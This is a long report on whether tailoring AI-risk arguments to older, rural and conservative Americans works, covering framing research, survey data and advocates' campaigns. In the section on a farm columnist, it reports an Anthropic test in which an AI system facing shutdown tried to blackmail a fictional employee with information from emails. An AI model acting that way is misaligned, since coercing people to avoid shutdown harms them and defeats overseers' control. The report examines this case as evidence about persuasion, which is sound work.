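# Tailoring arguments about AI risk to distant audiences, and whether it works

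## What does it mean to tailor an argument, and how can its effect be measured?

Tailoring an argument means choosing its theme, values, wording, speaker or channel to suit a particular audience. Political campaigns, charities and public-health agencies have long done this, and people who warn about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now do it too. Most of these advocates live in cities, hold degrees and work in or near the technology industry, unlike many of the Americans they hope to convince, such as older people in rural areas. Researchers can test whether tailoring helps, but the answer depends heavily on what they measure.

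Suppose an advocate wants a law requiring independent safety tests for the most advanced AI systems before companies release them. She tells a graduate student in machine learning that a system could behave well while its developers are watching and differently once millions of people use it. She tells a retired farmer that callers can use AI to copy a grandchild's voice and ask for money, and that a pesticide has to pass tests before anyone may sell it to him. She asks both of them for the same law. If she asked the farmer for a weaker one, she would be changing her policy as well as her argument.

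The two conversations can differ in theme, moral values, wording, messenger and channel. The theme is the part of the subject she talks about. The student heard about catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death or escapes human control. The farmer heard about near-term harms, which are present or imminent effects such as job loss, scams, harm to children and the costs of data centres. She might also appeal to different moral values, such as the student's concern for people everywhere and the farmer's sense of duty to family. Psychologists call it moral reframing when someone argues from what she takes to be the listener's values instead of her own. She can change the wording, so that "third-party evaluations of dangerous capabilities" becomes "outside inspectors". The messenger might be a researcher for the student and a neighbour or pastor for the farmer, and the channel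 might be a web forum for one and local radio for the other. Microtargeting is when a campaign uses data about individuals to decide who gets which message.

In principle, the advocate can change any one of these on its own. She could give the farmer the catastrophic theme in plainer words, for instance. In practice, changing one tends to change others. *Moral reframing* (Feinberg and Willer, 2019), a review of research on the technique, describes an experiment by Wolsko and colleagues in which conservatives found reworded environmental appeals persuasive largely because the values in them suggested that the speaker was a conservative. Changing the values had also changed the perceived messenger. So if the advocate changes all five things and the farmer agrees with her, she has learned very little about why.

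### Why the question arises for AI

The early case for catastrophic risk came from a small community whose members talked mostly to each other. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, to the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago. In 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the field's best-known thought experiment, the "paperclip maximizer". This machine's only goal is to make paperclips, and it turns everything it can reach, including people, into more of them. The example suits a philosophy seminar because it shows how a harmless-sounding goal can go wrong, but a farmer might reasonably wonder who would build such a machine.

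Until recently, most academics regarded work on AI risk as fringe, so researchers built their own forums, training programmes and funding sources. Transformer, a publication whose main funder also pays for much AI safety research, says the field clusters in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where funders and researchers often share offices and social circles. When David Krueger, an AI professor, asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in mainstream venues, one answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

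*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an academic study of the AI safety community, describes a typical way of joining it. A computer science student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows the online forums and takes a job at a technology company. The study examines four places where the community forms its ideas: forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. At each stage the newcomer meets people who already accept most of the premises, so nobody gets much practice defending them to someone who doesn't.

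The community's own surveys fill in the picture. Rethink Charity collected 2,513 responses in 2019 from effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that supplies much of the money for AI safety. Of these, 86 per cent were atheist, agnostic or non-religious, 72 per cent placed themselves on the left or centre left, and over 90 per cent had a post-secondary degree or were working towards one. Many effective altruists work on poverty or animal welfare, however, so a closer look at AI safety comes from Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. They questioned about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all of whom they found through LessWrong, a forum popular in the field. Most were under 30. Some 55 per cent called themselves progressive to some extent, and four people called themselves conservative. (For the male share the write-up gives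 both 84 per cent and "9 to 1".)

A sample of volunteers from one website can't give exact proportions for a whole field, but it would have to be very unusual to miss a conservative wing of any size. The age gap also appears elsewhere. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, by the organiser of an annual LessWrong census, roughly compares American adults with readers of Astral Codex Ten, a blog with an overlapping readership. The median age of American adults in the 2024 General Social Survey was 49. The blog's readers were younger, with more students and fewer retirees.

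Berg and colleagues also asked alignment researchers about their moral values. The researchers valued compassion highly and tradition little, while their views on liberty varied about as much as one would expect in any group. Feinberg and Willer report that both liberals and conservatives typically argue from their own moral convictions rather than those of the people they want to persuade. Given these two findings, one would expect alignment researchers, left to instinct, to write about preventing suffering and leave out tradition. This is an inference, since neither work examined messages about AI.

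Another reason to test messages instead of trusting instinct is that people can misjudge even their own peers. Berg and colleagues asked respondents to predict what their peers believed. Respondents predicted well which research directions the community favoured, but did poorly on other matters. For example, most did not expect artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across most intellectual work) within five years, yet they thought their colleagues did. Their hunches about more distant audiences, such as retired farmers, are probably no more reliable.

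### Framing and new information

Framing means presenting an issue so that some considerations stand out over others, without necessarily adding new facts. *Framing Theory*, an overview of the research, distinguishes two kinds of frame. Equivalency frames put logically identical content in different words. In the standard example, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Some participants read that a programme would save 200 people and others read that 400 would die under it. People's choices shifted with the description, even though the programme was the same. Emphasis frames draw attention to different relevant considerations, and nearly all framing of AI is of this kind. For example, an advocate can defensibly present safety tests as consumer protection or as national security, but the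 two descriptions are not equivalent.

Supplying information differs from framing, at least in principle. The advocate informs the farmer if she tells him for the first time that scammers can copy a voice, but she frames the question if he already knew and she reminds him just before asking about safety tests. The two can overlap. The political scientist Slothuus found that a frame can shift opinion by making an existing consideration weigh more, but also by changing the content of the considerations a person has in mind. Which of these happens depends partly on the person's political awareness and values. Because AI is such a new subject, a listener may have few considerations to reweigh, so much of what advocates call framing probably works by supplying new information.

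This distinction matters when interpreting experiments. If researchers show one group 200 words about AI scams and another group nothing, any difference in their responses might come from the facts or from the emphasis. To isolate the effect of framing, the researchers would need to give both groups the same facts and vary only the emphasis. An advocate who just wants the farmer's support may not care which one caused the effect, but if the facts alone were responsible, she could give everyone the same facts instead of tailoring her argument.

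### Four ways to measure persuasion

The cheapest method is to ask people which arguments they find convincing. Researchers do this with simple ratings or with MaxDiff, a survey method in which people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling message from a short list. They also use dial tests, in which focus group participants rate a speech or script moment by moment. All of these measure stated persuasion, or how convincing people say a message is. But people like arguments for things they already believe. A farmer who distrusts technology companies may give top marks to a message attacking them without changing his opinion. Ratings therefore don't show whether a message changed someone's mind, though they can warn advocates off messages that would annoy their audience.

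Researchers use randomised experiments to test whether a message changes people's views. They randomly choose who sees the message, then ask everyone the same question. Because the groups are formed at random, they should be alike on average in everything except whether they saw the message. The difference in outcome between the groups is called the treatment effect. Suppose 58 per cent of those who saw the message support safety tests, against 55 per cent of the control group, who did not see it. The treatment effect is 3 percentage points.

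The measured effect of a tailored argument depends on what it is compared with. In Feinberg and Willer's 2013 experiment, conservatives who read about pollution as filth and contamination reported more environmental concern than conservatives who read about devastation and harm. On its own, this comparison shows which message worked better, but not whether either worked better than no message, because the weaker one may have lowered concern.

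The wording of the outcome question also affects the measured result. In *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, readers of Astral Codex Ten appear less worried about AI than the general public, even though the readership is close to the AI safety community. This is because the General Social Survey asked about AI taking over jobs, while the blog asked about existential risk, meaning catastrophic risk that threatens humanity's survival or future. An experiment on AI messages can be misleading in the same way if it reports a shift in worry about jobs as a shift in "concern about AI".

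In most experiments, participants answer the outcome question within minutes of receiving the message. To find out whether the change lasts, researchers have to contact the same people again after days or weeks, including the control group, whose views may have drifted in the meantime. A 3-point effect that fades within days is of little use to someone planning for a later vote.

Finally, researchers can look at what people do. Among the studies Feinberg and Willer review, one by Feygina and colleagues gave participants a petition to sign, and one by Kljajic and Feinberg looked at donations to charity. Actions are better evidence than opinions, though they vary enormously in how much effort they take, from clicking on a petition at the end of an online survey to driving to a town meeting.

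### Whether the tailoring itself helped

A message can succeed on every one of these measures even if its tailoring contributed nothing. Suppose the farmer's message raises support for safety tests by 3 points among conservatives and 3 points among liberals. The message is useful to an advocate, but its matching effect is zero. The matching effect is how much more a message moves the group it was written for than other groups, so a zero here means the message didn't persuade through a special fit with conservatives.

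The two quantities can differ in other ways. The table below gives invented figures, in percentage points of support, for three imaginary messages that the advocate wrote for conservatives.

| Message | Treatment effect, conservatives | Treatment effect, liberals | Matching effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside inspectors | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| Patriotism | +3 | −1 | +4 |
| Scams | +5 | +6 | −1 |

The patriotic message has the largest matching effect, but choosing it would be a mistake because it does no better than the inspectors message among conservatives and loses support among liberals. The scam message works best for both groups, even though its matching effect is negative. Separate messages are worth the effort only if different groups have different best messages, and a positive matching effect for one message doesn't show that they do.

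A larger effect among conservatives may not mean that the message fits them well. If 90 per cent of liberals already support safety tests and only 50 per cent of conservatives do, there are far more conservatives left to persuade, and almost any competent message might have a larger effect on them. Researchers can check for this by also testing a message that wasn't written with conservatives in mind. If it produces the same gap, the groups' starting points explain the difference.

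Matching effects are also hard to detect, because each is a difference between two differences and carries the sampling error of both. Suppose an experiment has 4,000 people, half conservative and half liberal, half of each group sees the message, and support is near 50 per cent. The 95 per cent margin of error is about 3 points for the treatment effect across everyone, over 4 points for the effect within one group, and about 6 points for the matching effect. Reducing the last margin to 3 points would take about 17,000 people, or fewer if researchers also record each person's opinion beforehand. A study of ordinary size may therefore fail to detect a modest matching effect.

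### Which audience a finding describes

Americans who are "rural", "older", "conservative" and "religious" are overlapping groups, but they aren't a single audience. A Black grandmother in rural Mississippi may be devout and vote Democratic all her life, and a 30-year-old conservative may live in central Dallas and never go to church. Each label also suggests a different kind of tailoring. Age might affect which channel to use, faith who should deliver the message, and conservatism which moral values to appeal to.

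Most studies of persuasion measure only party or ideology. The research that Feinberg and Willer review mainly compares liberals with conservatives, while Feygina and colleagues instead measured a related trait, the tendency to defend the existing social system. These findings apply to the retired farmer only to the extent that he responds as other conservatives do, and an average can hide the difference if he doesn't. Suppose one in ten conservatives in an experiment is both rural and over 65. If the message moved the other conservatives by 3.3 points and didn't move this group at all, the average effect among conservatives would still be about 3 points.

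## What do older, rural and conservative Americans already think about AI?

Republicans are about as worried about AI as Democrats are. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that in June 2025, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats, including independents who lean towards each party, were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. About one in ten in each party were more excited than concerned. Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021, but their concern fell by 9 points after 2023, while Democratic concern rose from 31 per cent in 2021 to 46 per cent in 2023 and 51 per cent in 2025.

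Differently worded questions produce similar results. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 adults for the University of Wisconsin in October 2025. They found that 47 per cent of Republicans and 49 per cent of Democrats put AI in the top two of five categories of risk to society. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, Republicans were slightly less pessimistic than Democrats. Some 37 per cent of Republicans expected AI to affect society badly over the next 20 years, against 43 per cent of Democrats. Republicans had about as much experience of using the technology, with 49 per cent using chatbots, against 50 per cent of Democrats.

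The parties are further apart on what government should do. In February and March 2026 the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adults whether government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The centre's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans answered "too little". Most other Republicans answered "about the right amount", and 7 per cent said "too much", according to the full tables in the centre's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Few Republicans seem to oppose regulation outright, though someone who wants no rules at all might also answer "about the right amount", since there are so few federal rules.

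### Older people are wary but unsure

People aged 65 and over are more likely than any other age group to be more concerned than excited about AI. In June 2026, 59 per cent of them were, compared with 52 per cent of all adults, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. Only 4 per cent of the older group were more excited than concerned. Yet in the February survey they were the least likely to predict that AI would have a bad effect on society, at 35 per cent, compared with 48 per cent of adults under 30. Eom and colleagues similarly found that older people were the least likely to call AI highly risky for society, though they were also the least likely to call it highly beneficial.

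The wording of the questions probably explains this. "More concerned than excited" compares two feelings, so someone who is mildly uneasy and not at all excited gives the same answer as someone who is terrified. Older people feel very little excitement about AI. Many are also undecided. In Pew Research Center's February survey, 21 per cent of those 65 and over were unsure how AI would affect society, against 8 per cent of those under 30. The older group was also less likely to use chatbots (23 per cent, against 66 per cent of the youngest adults). Non-users of all ages gave lack of interest as their main reason, and fewer than a third said that not knowing how to use chatbots was a major reason.

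So a retired farmer is more likely to hold a vaguely unfavourable view of AI than a settled one, and he may be quite hopeful about parts of it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 63 per cent of people 65 and over expected AI to help medical research, compared with 43 per cent of adults under 30. An advocate who talks as though nothing good could come of AI may contradict something the farmer believes.

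Polls differ on which generation is more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 63 per cent of people 65 and over expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, against 73 per cent of adults under 30. Generation Z was also the most pessimistic generation in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But a CBS News poll in May found younger people somewhat less likely than older people to expect job losses. Only 8 per cent of people 65 and over told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that they worried about losing their own job or hours to AI, mainly because 73 per cent weren't working.

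Scams are harder to assess, because evidence that older people are vulnerable to them doesn't show that they fear them. Axios' *How to talk to grandma about ChatGPT* describes a quiz in which older adults mistook real online content for fake, or fake for real, about a third of the time, even when they felt fairly confident. The Annenberg surveys covered 13 areas that AI might affect, but not scams. The nearest was personal privacy and data security, where 64 per cent of people 65 and over expected harm in the summer of 2026, compared with 72 per cent of those under 30. This gives no sign that older people are unusually anxious, although a question about a cloned voice asking for money might well get a different response.

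Older Americans support regulating AI at least as much as everyone else does. In the spring, 73 per cent of them said the government had done too little, compared with 65 per cent of all adults.

### Rural people are less hopeful

Fewer surveys report results by residence. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from the University of Chicago's energy policy institute (EPIC), describes one from 2025. In it, 15 per cent of rural residents thought AI would do more to help than hurt society, compared with 25 per cent of urban residents.

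The Nebraska Rural Poll, a postal survey run by the state university, is an older and more detailed source. In 2024 it was sent to more than 5,800 households outside the cities and received 1,010 replies. Vogt (2024), in *Rural Poll shows many unfamiliar with and distrustful of AI*, reports that 27 per cent of respondents had used AI tools. Just over half were "not at all" confident that AI was being used in the public's best interest, and another 31 per cent were only slightly confident. About 64 per cent expected AI to reduce job opportunities or otherwise affect them badly, but 44 per cent expected it to improve health care and 40 per cent saw benefits for agriculture.

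Vogt also found that people who felt better informed about AI were more confident in it, and took this as a sign that education matters. Learning about AI may have raised their confidence, or people who already liked AI may have been more willing to read about it. A survey taken at one moment can't separate the two explanations, so advocates can't assume that telling rural people more about AI will by itself make them more worried, or less.

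Data centres, which house the computers that AI runs on, have brought the technology physically into farming areas. In February 2026, researchers at the University of Illinois and Purdue University asked about 1,000 adults to rate their worry about the effects of data centres from 1 to 7. Rural residents averaged 5.41 for electricity costs, and more than half of them chose 6 or 7, according to farmdoc daily, an Illinois farm economics site. Urban and suburban residents were also worried about electricity costs, averaging 5.11. Investigate Midwest's *Data centers have moved into rural America. So have the concerns* (2026) stresses that rural people were more worried than others, but a gap of 0.3 points could partly be chance in a sample of this size.

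### Why polls say so little about people who are both

These findings describe older people and rural people separately. Pollsters rarely publish figures for people who are both, largely because an ordinary poll reaches so few of them.

Suppose a fifth of American adults are rural and a quarter of those are over 65. A poll of 1,000 adults would then include about 50 rural people over 65. For a percentage near 50, the 95 per cent margin of sampling error, in points, is roughly 98 divided by the square root of the number of people asked. That is 3 points either way for the whole sample, but 14 for the group of 50. If 60 per cent of that group said AI worried them, the true figure for rural Americans over 65 could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 74 per cent.

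In practice the margin is wider, because pollsters weight their samples. They count some respondents more than others so that the sample resembles the population, which makes the estimates less precise. In Pew Research Center's February survey, 127 people had heard nothing at all about AI. The simple formula gives a margin of just under 9 points for this group, but the published margin is 10, because weighting reduced the group's precision to that of 97 respondents. With the weighting in Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, the 14-point margin for 50 people would grow to about 18 points.

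Comparisons have even wider margins of error. If a pollster interviewed 50 older rural people in spring and a different 50 in autumn, the results would have to differ by about 20 points before anyone could be confident that opinion had changed. In a message experiment with 1,000 participants, about 25 older rural people would see the message and 25 wouldn't. The margin of error on the message's effect in that group would be 28 points, far too wide to detect a 3-point shift in opinion.

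Making a national poll larger reduces the margin of error for older rural adults only slowly. A survey the size of the February one, with 5,119 people, would include about 256 of them, for a margin of 6 points before weighting. Getting the margin down to 3 points would take over 21,000 adults. Weighting by residence doesn't solve the problem either. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey that adjusts for whether people live in urban, suburban or rural areas, which should make the national figures more accurate but doesn't increase the number of rural interviews.

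Sampling the group directly is much cheaper. The American Communities Project (2025) divides the country into 15 kinds of community and samples each separately. It interviewed 395 people in "Graying America" and telephoned another 300 in "Aging Farmlands", giving a margin of error of about 6 points for Aging Farmlands. But these are samples of ageing places, whose residents include young adults. A poll of 2,000 rural voters would be better. If a quarter of them were over 65, it could measure older rural voters' views to within 4 or 5 points.

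For now, we can only infer what older rural Republicans think about AI from the views of the three overlapping groups. Older people are wary, rural people are less hopeful than urban ones, and Republicans are about as concerned as Democrats. It would be surprising if people in all three groups were relaxed about AI, but this evidence is too indirect for a numerical estimate.

### Worry is not the same as priority

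A person can worry about AI and still care far more about the price of food. Researchers call the importance someone gives an issue its salience. Asking people whether they are worried doesn't measure salience, because they can say they are worried about every issue they're asked about.

*How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 people for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that has publicly opposed federal efforts to block state AI laws. Besides a national sample, Toscano and Stone recruited heavily in Michigan and five Republican states: Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee and Utah. Nationally, 71 per cent of voters called AI either "a big threat" or "concerning". The only other answers were "intriguing" and "exciting", so people with mixed feelings had to choose a positive or negative one. That probably explains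 much of why the figure is higher than in Pew Research Center's February survey, where 40 per cent predicted a bad effect on society and another 31 per cent expected good and bad in equal measure.

Toscano and Stone also asked parents what worried them about their children's future. AI's effect on job prospects came in the middle of the list, at 38 per cent. Health (51 per cent), crime (50), the quality of education (47) and mental health (42) ranked higher, while the decline of society's morals (33), religious practice (26) and climate change (21) ranked lower. Toscano and Stone reasonably consider this a remarkable rise for a subject that most parents had barely heard of three years earlier, and the question covered only one way AI might affect a child. But the respondents all had children at home, which gives them more reason than most people to think about the job market of the 2040s.

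Rural voters have more immediate concerns than AI. The Associated Press and KFF, a health policy organisation, polled more than 2,000 of them in August 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Rural voters still back Trump, but rising costs threaten his standing* (2026), they worried most about the costs of groceries, gas and health care, and about three-quarters rated the cost of living where they lived as only fair or poor. They wanted to hear from politicians about household costs and fraud in government programmes more than about guns or abortion. AI is a newer and more abstract issue than either of those, so it will probably struggle to get their attention.

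Toscano and Stone, who also tested quotations about AI from public figures, found some evidence on the other side in an experiment on voting. They told each respondent about a Democratic or Republican candidate with one randomly chosen position on AI, and asked whether this would make them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Trump voters in Republican states favoured Republican candidates who would make AI companies liable for harming children. So a candidate's position on AI can matter to conservatives once they know about it. But AI was the only issue respondents heard about, whereas real voters also hear about petrol prices and immigration. Toscano and Stone advise treating the reported changes of vote with caution.

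### What changed during 2026

The Annenberg researchers repeated their survey in June and July 2026, and 1,241 people took part both times. The table gives percentages of each group.

| Group | Government has done too little: Feb–Mar | Government has done too little: June–July | Oppose new data centres in their area: Feb–Mar | Oppose new data centres in their area: June–July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
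| All adults | 65 | 68 | 49 | 61 |
| Democrats | 77 | 80 | 57 | 69 |
| Republicans | 53 | 58 | 39 | 54 |
| Aged 18–29 | 70 | 74 | 58 | 70 |
| Aged 65 and over | 73 | 70 | 41 | 57 |

The shift in opinion on regulation is small enough to be chance, including the 5 points among Republicans. So is the fall from 42 to 39 per cent in the share of adults who expected AI to be bad for the country. But opposition to data centres rose by 12 points in four months, with a margin of error of about 5 points either way, and it rose by more among Republicans and older people. The share of people 65 and over who supported having a new data centre nearby fell from a third in the spring to 17 per cent by summer.

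Opposition to data centres may have little to do with AI as such. *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*, from Harvard's Salata Institute, a climate institute, describes a November 2025 YouGov survey of 1,000 adults that asked about data centres alongside a petrochemical plant, a car factory and a large warehouse. People judged data centres much as they judged the other big industrial projects. A farmer who goes to a county meeting to stop a data centre is thinking about water, land and his power bill, and may have no opinion on whether anyone should test AI systems before release. The flat figures on regulation suggest that concern about data centres had not yet changed people's views on regulating AI.

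General worry about AI rose slightly between June 2025 and June 2026, and it rose more among people under 30 than among those 65 and over. In Pew Research Center's surveys, the share of all adults who felt more concerned than excited went from 50 to 52 per cent. It went from 47 to 55 per cent in the younger group and from 56 to 59 per cent in the older one. Older people's concern had risen much more between 2022 and 2023, from 45 to 61 per cent, when ChatGPT was in its first year.

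### Disagreement, low priority or distrust

If advocates struggle with these audiences, the main reason can't be a basic disagreement about whether AI is worrying. There is also little disagreement about holding companies responsible. In Toscano and Stone's national sample, about 80 per cent of respondents wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children, and about 69 per cent wanted heavy fines if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. Support for such measures tended to be higher in the five Republican states than in the national sample.

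Catastrophic risk might be an exception. People can favour punishing a company for a disaster without believing that the disaster is at all likely. Pollsters more often ask about near-term harms, such as those to privacy and jobs. Voters were most negative about these two areas in a Fox News poll covered in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026). So a farmer and an advocate could both worry about AI but have quite different harms in mind.

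Most Republicans distrust both the government and companies on AI, but Democrats now distrust them more. In 2024, 70 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026 the Republican figure had fallen to 61 per cent and the Democratic one had risen to 74, according to Pew Research Center. The change of president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump is the obvious explanation, though the survey can't prove it. Republicans had also become less distrustful of AI companies than Democrats were, with 53 per cent lacking confidence in them, against 65 per cent of Democrats.

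The level of distrust depends on how the question is worded. Pew Research Center reports that in March 2025, 54 per cent of Republicans said they trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats. The question also asked about the European Union and China, so Republicans may have found their own country reassuring by comparison. Their party also held the White House at the time. If their confidence depends on who is in charge, it could fall again after an election.

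Many Republicans must therefore want more regulation while doubting that government would do it well, since majorities hold each view. For them, who regulates AI could matter as much as the argument for regulating it. Party loyalty could also weaken support, because a proposal associated with one party might quickly lose the other party's supporters. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have handled eight policy areas better than he had. AI regulation was the least polarised of the eight, yet 73 per cent of Democrats and only 8 per cent of Republicans thought she would have done better.

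It is less clear how much these audiences trust the advocates themselves. Questions about trust in governments and companies don't settle this, because many of the advocates are researchers. Eom and colleagues note that Republicans and Democrats differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, though they hardly differ in their views on the risks of AI.

For rural voters, AI's low priority is probably a larger obstacle than distrust, because they are so worried about the cost of living. A farmer may readily agree that somebody should test AI systems before release but still worry more about the price of diesel. Distrust matters most when the conversation turns to who should enforce a rule. Older people present a further difficulty, because many have no firm view on AI.

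## How have advocates adapted their arguments about AI for these audiences?

One way to reach rural voters who worry more about the price of diesel than about AI is to talk about diesel first and bring up AI once they trust the speaker. Tom Perriello, a Democrat running for Congress in a mostly rural part of Virginia, took this approach when he launched his campaign in December 2025. He had been a visiting scholar at Stanford's Cyber Policy Center and had wanted to talk about AI for years. But he writes in a September 2026 article for The New Republic that he decided to avoid the subject for a few months and talk about the cost of groceries, health care, rent and childcare.

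He now thinks this was a mistake. In his first week, voters asked him about AI at every event. Parents wanted to know how to protect their children from addiction and self-harm, and their ageing parents from scams. Several pastors suggested that the devil was at work. At a farmers' market, a 73-year-old watermelon grower broke off from discussing fertiliser and diesel costs to ask about "rogue bots", which he thought might kill everyone. At one town hall, a third of the questions were about AI, or over half if questions about data centres are included.

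This is a candidate's account of his own campaign, and people who attend a Democrat's town halls are hardly typical of a district that elected a Republican by 15 points in 2024. Some of them may also have known that he was interested in the subject. The account is also consistent with polls in which rural voters put living costs first, since the grower was complaining about his costs when he thought of the bots. But it suggests that some older rural people already think about catastrophic risk, and an advocate who assumed they could only be interested in scams would have misjudged the grower.

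Perriello also changed how he talked about the risk. At Stanford, people opened conversations by giving their "p(doom)", the probability they assign to AI causing a catastrophe, and then discussed when superintelligence might arrive. In the article, he instead compares AI to a lawnmower. People who buy a mower can assume it won't blow up or cut off a leg, because regulations and liability laws give the manufacturer good reason to make it safe. He thinks people should be able to expect at least as much of AI.

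Perriello uses the lawnmower example alongside warnings about catastrophe. He lists four things that voters want, and the first is that nobody should have the power to build, for private profit, a machine that might wipe out humanity. The others are safe products, a say over technology that affects their lives, and decently paid jobs. He criticizes AI safety researchers for talking about the danger they understand best and often leaving out the dangers that other people know from experience. He wants national safety standards and liability laws, which many of those researchers could support too.

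Perriello offered readers of a left-leaning national magazine a plan for governing AI, but his local speeches emphasised power lines and data centres. WVTF's *Perriello takes a victory lap* (2026) describes him celebrating his party's primary win in August by attacking Valley Link, a proposed power line that would cross nine counties to supply data centres. He complained that the counties would have no say in it and earn nothing from it. In WVTF's *5th District Candidate Tom Perriello (D)*, he calls data centres an attack on property rights and farmland, then moves on to AI "guardrails" and protecting children.

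### A farm columnist retells a laboratory test

In *AI* (2025), a column in the farming publication Farmers Hotline, Alex Shewbirt starts with a frightening test by Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot. The company gave an AI system access to a fictional employee's email account. When the system detected that it was about to be shut down, it found sensitive personal information in the emails and tried to blackmail the user into cancelling the shutdown. Shewbirt adds that, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, most other major systems tested reacted similarly.

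Shewbirt doesn't say how often this happened or how far the set-up pushed the system towards blackmail, which a researcher would want to know. Instead, Shewbirt complains, in terms farmers will recognise, that the government will regulate a farmer over a fence near a stream on his own land and lecture ranchers about methane, yet is indifferent to a technology that attempts blackmail. This appeal to fairness gives readers who resent regulation a reason to want some for AI, but it could equally be a reason to regulate farmers less. Shewbirt ends by asking for "real guardrails" without naming any, so a reader who agreed with every word might support independent safety tests, a total ban or something much weaker.

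In a column for farmers, Shewbirt reassures readers that AI won't replace farmers, welders or diesel mechanics any time soon, and that it can't treat a cow's infected hoof. An outsider would probably have warned them about their jobs. Shewbirt flatters their skills and warns them instead about a machine that resists being turned off, which is close to what worries safety researchers most. There is no sign of how readers reacted, so the column is evidence only of what one rural writer thought would work.

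### AI as a false god

Joe Allen set up lighting and sound systems for concerts until the pandemic stopped that work. He then began travelling the country and writing about the dangers of new technology, and he became a regular on *War Room*, the podcast of Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist. In March 2026 he spoke to a conservative audience of several hundred at First Baptist Church in the middle of Dallas, which has a congregation of about 16,000 and is led by a longtime ally of Trump.

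In *This anti-AI evangelist is growing more popular*, Gold reports that Allen told his audience he objects to people treating AI as a god that knows better than they do what is good and true, though not to modern technology as such. Allen claimed that the "tech elite" wanted to replace God with a religion of AI, and warned that AI preys on children. One of his slides showed a Shoggoth, a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, with the faces of AI executives pasted onto its tentacles.

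People who work on AI use the Shoggoth as a metaphor for their uncertainty about what goes on inside the models. The slide adds the executives' faces, so the monster stands for the people in charge. In the technical argument, the danger is that developers will build something they don't understand and can't control. Allen argues that they are doing wrong even if the machine works exactly as they intend.

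This affects what a listener might ask for. Independent safety tests address the technical worry but do little about idolatry, because people can still idolize a system that passes them. A parishioner could accept everything Allen said and have no particular reason to support a law on testing. She might want people to stop using or building chatbots, or she might just pray about it.

Bannon sent Allen on the road mostly because of Allen's personal qualities. Bannon told Gold he had known early on that Allen would appeal to working-class and lower-middle-class Americans, and called him "perfect for that audience" because of his background in theology, Southern mannerisms and way with a crowd. Bannon also has political aims. In Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026), he predicts that AI will dominate the year's politics and asks whether the "tech bros" or the American people will run the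 country. He moves easily between these political arguments and talk of "summoning the demon".

Allen doesn't seem to have invented the religious argument just for churches. He has a degree from Boston University's programme in religion and science, and he used similar ideas at an evening event in Nashville, where he described one of Sam Altman's projects as part of a "digital beast system". According to Blaze Media's *The Emperor vs. the Twink*, he opened that talk with an expletive and built it around Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk, with crude jokes about both. Judging by these two reports, he was more polite at First Baptist but expressed much the same beliefs.

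Gold spoke to Elizabeth Gomez Crocker, a Trump supporter who wanted AI development to slow down to allow more research. That is close to what many safety advocates want, but the worry she mentioned was AI replacing jobs rather than God. She may well have held this view before Allen came to Dallas.

### Safety organisations go to church

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, has included faith groups in its campaign. The fullest account is a hostile one, The Dossier's *The Missionaries of AI Doom*. It describes a programme that offers religious organisations grants of $30,000 to $300,000 for projects on "the challenges posed by the AGI race" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). The institute has also funded Buddhist and joint Muslim and Christian initiatives. In May 2025 two evangelical ministers, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez,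 signed an open letter to Trump about AI, which the institute's representatives distributed to journalists. The article objects that the theology varies with the audience while the political aim stays the same.

One project, *Religious Voices and Responsible AI*, offers one curriculum for evangelical Christians and another for Muslims. It is run by the Institute for Security and Technology and the organisation AI and Faith, and The Dossier reports that the Future of Life Institute funds it. The Muslim version includes a five-unit handbook for participants and a guide and slides for discussion leaders. The organisers have adapted the values and wording to each faith and arranged for other people to deliver the message.

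The Dossier also implies, much less convincingly, that the clergy's concern isn't genuine. Two ministers can accept help publicizing a letter and still mean what it says. Some clergy take up the subject without help. Mint's *AI has a god problem* describes Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in Orangeburg, South Carolina, who preached that AI "wants to be God" because his congregation of about 150 kept asking him about it. He said that in roughly 50 years of preaching he had never seen greater anxiety about anything, including war and the economy.

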